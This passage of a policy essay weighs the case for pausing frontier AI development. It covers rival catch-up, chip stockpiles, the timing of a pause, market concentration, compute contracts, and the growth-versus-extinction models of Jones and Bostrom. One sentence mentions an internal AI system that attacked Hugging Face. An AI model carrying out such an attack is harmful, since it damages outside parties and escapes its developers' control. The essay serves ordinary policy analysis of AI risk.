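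### Rivals that keep going

Villasenor pointed out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, so other countries would gain the know-how and the jobs. Free Beacon called stopping alone "unilateral disarmament" by a country already under cyberattack. R Street recalled that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

This objection needs its own term in the calculation. Let q be the chance that the pause lets a less careful rival take the lead, and L the loss if that happens, as a share of V. The condition becomes

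Δp > c + q × L.

If a year's pause has a 20 percent chance of putting such a rival ahead, and that would lose 10 percent of the value at stake, the expected loss is 2 percent. The pause then has to cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points instead of one to be worthwhile.

The size of q depends mainly on how long the pause lasts compared with the leader's advantage. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American models and methods. A three-month halt would then leave q close to zero. An 18-month halt by the United States alone could bring q close to one, and the pause would then have to cut the risk by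 about 1.5 + 10 = 11.5 points.

The project also argues that racing might not protect the American lead. American companies cannot yet defend their models against theft by a foreign government, so China could obtain superhuman systems soon after the United States built them. Slower development would give companies time to improve their security. If the lead nearly disappeared, the United States could speed up again.

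These estimates come from people who favour pacing. A lead that the United States uses up now will also be unavailable later, when the models may be more dangerous. L is uncertain too. If the rival took similar precautions, it would add little to the chance of catastrophe, and the loss would be mainly commercial and military, which matters much more to the country that paused than to the world as a whole. An agreement that binds both countries would reduce q, though the risk of a secret programme would remain.

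### Chips and methods that pile up

During a halt to training, companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Bostrom warns that when the halt ends, developers could use all of this at once and advance faster than if they had never stopped. The world would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. If computing power doubles every six months, a company ends a one-year pause with four times as much and can skip two steps.

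Gan's model provides an answer to this objection. It treats the risk of each month that a powerful AI is running separately from the risk of each step to a stronger one. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory has more chips when it resumes, so it spends less time at the most dangerous capability levels. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13, because a dangerous AI is running throughout.

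The result depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous whether a company takes it quickly or slowly. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if the danger grows more than proportionally with speed. That seems likely, since testers and regulators need time to understand each model before the next one replaces it. But legislators can reduce the jump by ending the pause gradually. Suppose a pause lasts a year, and a cap then lets the largest training run double every three months instead of every six. Developers would return to the old trend after another year, not on the first day. A long pause would need more than a cap, because the stock of chips would be much larger. Limits on making chips that can train models, as in the hardwired pause, would address that directly.

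### Studying the newest models

Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly in the first weeks or months after a system with general intelligence exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help with their work. Fast progress might continue for about a year, then slow down for several years, and eventually almost stop. An early pause would use up time and political support before this rapid progress begins. Under the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it at scale.

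Researchers could go on studying existing models, so this objection counts mainly against long pauses. Gan's model shows what a badly timed pause would cost. It begins with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and compares starting a 12-month pause at once with starting it at the best time:

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Share of early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk left if the pause starts at once | Risk left if it starts in the best month |
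|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if better models make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models also go out of date. Even then, the loss from starting too early is three percentage points. The loss from starting too late could be far larger, since three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months. The AI Futures Project adds a practical reason not to wait, which is that by the time everyone accepts that AI has reached the agreed level, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

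### Freezes that protect the leaders

A freeze can preserve the ranking of the companies on the day it starts. The leaders keep the best models and the customers, and newcomers lose their chance to overtake them. Villasenor noted the irony of an antitrust agency, the Federal Trade Commission, ordering rivals to stop and restart together. Compulsory approvals also favour big companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever the applicant's size. A $5 million assessment would hardly matter to a frontier laboratory, but it would take a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million.

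Legislators can avoid much of this. *AI breakout time* (2026), a proposal for an enforceable pause, distinguishes between freezing each company at its own level and letting the others catch up with the leader but go no further. Letting them catch up would preserve competition on price and service, but more companies would then hold the most dangerous models permitted, which would create more opportunities for theft. An approval requirement can include a threshold that exempts small developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare companies that are not working at the frontier.

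With those provisions, the objection mostly concerns the frontier. Nobody could enter by building a better model than the leader's until the pause ended, and that loss would grow with the length of the pause.

### Contracts and shareholders

AI companies are making financial commitments that they can meet only if they keep growing. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. The company would therefore owe an average of roughly $41 billion a year whether or not it trains any models. The article also warns that once pension and index funds hold shares in frontier developers, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose a slowdown.

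Companies could keep using their chips during a halt to training. The simplest option the AI Futures Project describes would require them to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would still earn money from their existing models, but their earnings would not rise in proportion to the computing power serving customers. In Gan's model, a laboratory normally gives customers 45 percent of its computing power, and the value of the service rises with the square root of the amount. Giving them everything would multiply the computing power by 2.2 but the value by only about 1.5. Companies would probably have to cut prices, and investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose money. Bostrom also lists a recession among the possible effects of a pause, and a recession would hurt people who own no AI shares.

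The *Common Dreams* article suggests that each developer's licence include a power to pause that no "take-or-pay" contract can override. These contracts oblige a buyer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The article also proposes that companies tell investors whether their contracts allow a safety pause without a penalty. Both measures would be much easier to introduce before the next round of contracts. The objection is a good prediction of how companies will behave but a weaker argument about what society should do, since shareholders accepted the risk in return for possible profits.

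### Which inputs anyone knows

| Input | What people know | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a year's wait (c) | How many people die each year, and of what | How many of them advanced AI would save, and how soon |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe (Δp) | Very little | The starting risk, and how much safety research lowers it |
| Chance that a rival takes the lead (q) | How models compare on public tests | How fast the rival would advance with no new American models to copy |
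| Loss if it does (L) | Very little | How careful the rival would be, and how it would use its lead |

Δp matters most and is the least certain. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Median estimates of the risk in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, while the AI Futures Project's worked example uses 75 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 5 percent, and that a year's pause would remove a tenth of it, gets a Δp of half a percentage point and should reject the pause if c is 1 percent. Someone who accepts Gan's scenario gets a Δp of up to 60 percentage points, and could support the pause even if it were certain to put a less careful rival ahead and L were 50 percent.

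### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a small yearly chance of killing everyone. His answer is to continue until

v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In this formula, c stands for consumption per person as a multiple of today's level. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

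If δ is 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If they tire slowly, which economists model with logarithmic utility, v = 6 + ln(c). Consumption then has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one in three total chance of extinction. If they are more cautious, which Jones represents by a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, v = 7c − 1. Consumption then has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and brings a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, society should stop when v reaches 5. Americans have already passed that level, so they should stop at once under either assumption about utility. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

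Jones also considers a one-time gamble that offers 10 percent growth at some risk of extinction. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the gamble is worth taking if that risk is at most 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent. Extra wealth is worth less to people the richer they are, but a longer life directly offsets the risk of an early death. The medical benefits are therefore a much better reason than growth to accept the risk.

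Placing more weight on future generations lowers the acceptable risk in the model if AI brings no medical gains. But if AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that a risk of up to 90 percent can be acceptable, because refusing AI would also deny longer lives to every later generation. This result compares using AI now with never using it, whereas a pause postpones the longer lives by only a few years.

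Jones leaves safety research out of the model, and notes that it might be best to wait until research has lowered the risk. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed some of the best solutions, and that pausing is best in certain cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. Superintelligence that went well would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, people gain life expectancy when

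(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. So the launch is worth it for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The more realistic question is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

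where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, and m₁ = 1/1,400 is the chance afterwards. It gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
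| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research moves very fast, the best wait is short because the system is soon safe enough to launch. Waiting for very slow research isn't worthwhile unless the risk is high. In Bostrom's more detailed versions of the model, which include the burst of safety progress described earlier, the best choice is often to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. Safety tests improve the result because developers can launch early if the system passes and keep working if it fails.

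Bostrom's value for m₀ probably makes the waits too short. Bostrom derives it from an average of 40 remaining years, as if one person in 40 died each year. Because most deaths come in old age, the actual death rate is about 0.76 percent a year, less than a third of Bostrom's. With that rate in the formula, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that halves every year is about 4.3 years instead of 2.6.

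Leaving out future generations makes an even larger difference. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of the value at stake, so almost any reduction in the risk justifies the delay. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be right when future generations count. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that safe superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others. Bostrom does not draw a policy from the models, partly because a badly run pause could drive work underground or become permanent.

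### A halt and a review cost different amounts

A halt delays every later model by the full length of the halt. A review usually causes less delay, but how much depends on what the company may do while it waits. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every four months, and each generation needs a one-month review. If the company can start the next generation during the review, every model reaches the public one month late, and the delay doesn't grow. If it has to wait for the result, each cycle takes five months, and after nine generations the company is nine months behind. If each year of delay means a loss of 1 percent, the first arrangement loses about 0.08 percentage points and the second, after nine generations, about 0.75.

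The shorter-delay arrangement lets a company use an unreviewed model internally to help build its successor. That would exempt from review the kind of internal system that attacked Hugging Face, so some of the extra delay under the stricter arrangement adds protection.

The American interventions of summer 2026 were short. The order against Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, which at the same rate is a loss of about 0.05 points, even if customers had no substitute. Deadlines limit the longest delay. With a 30-day review and one 30-day extension, no model is delayed more than 60 days, a loss of about 0.16 points, although automatic approval at the deadline may let a dangerous model through. Exemptions reduce the average delay. If a company makes 20 releases a year and only two are new frontier models, exempting the other 18 cuts the average from 30 days to three.

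Some proposals would slow development only when there is evidence of danger. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, researchers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies would have incentives to change how they use their resources once they passed that point. The researchers also warn against broad bans on data centres.

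Conditions can replace a halt for data centres too. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) objects that a freeze treats a serious project and a speculative one alike. Depp would instead require construction milestones, minimum payments like those in AEP Ohio's terms, and deposits that developers lose if they make no progress. Utilities adopted at least 38 special tariffs for large users between 2018 and early 2026, according to a study cited by Depp and funded by the data centre industry. These conditions work well for costs that can be priced, but no deposit would cover the loss of control over an AI system.

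A strict review can also take longer than a halt. In Gan's model, a fixed pause lasts as long as its rules specify, so if safety research goes worse than expected, the result is higher risk. Under a cap on monthly risk, development instead waits until the research has made it safe enough. A cap that delays progress by 12 months under Gan's main assumptions delays it by 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and by 52 if it is a quarter as productive. A deadline can end such a delay only by letting the company go ahead at a higher risk than the cap allows.
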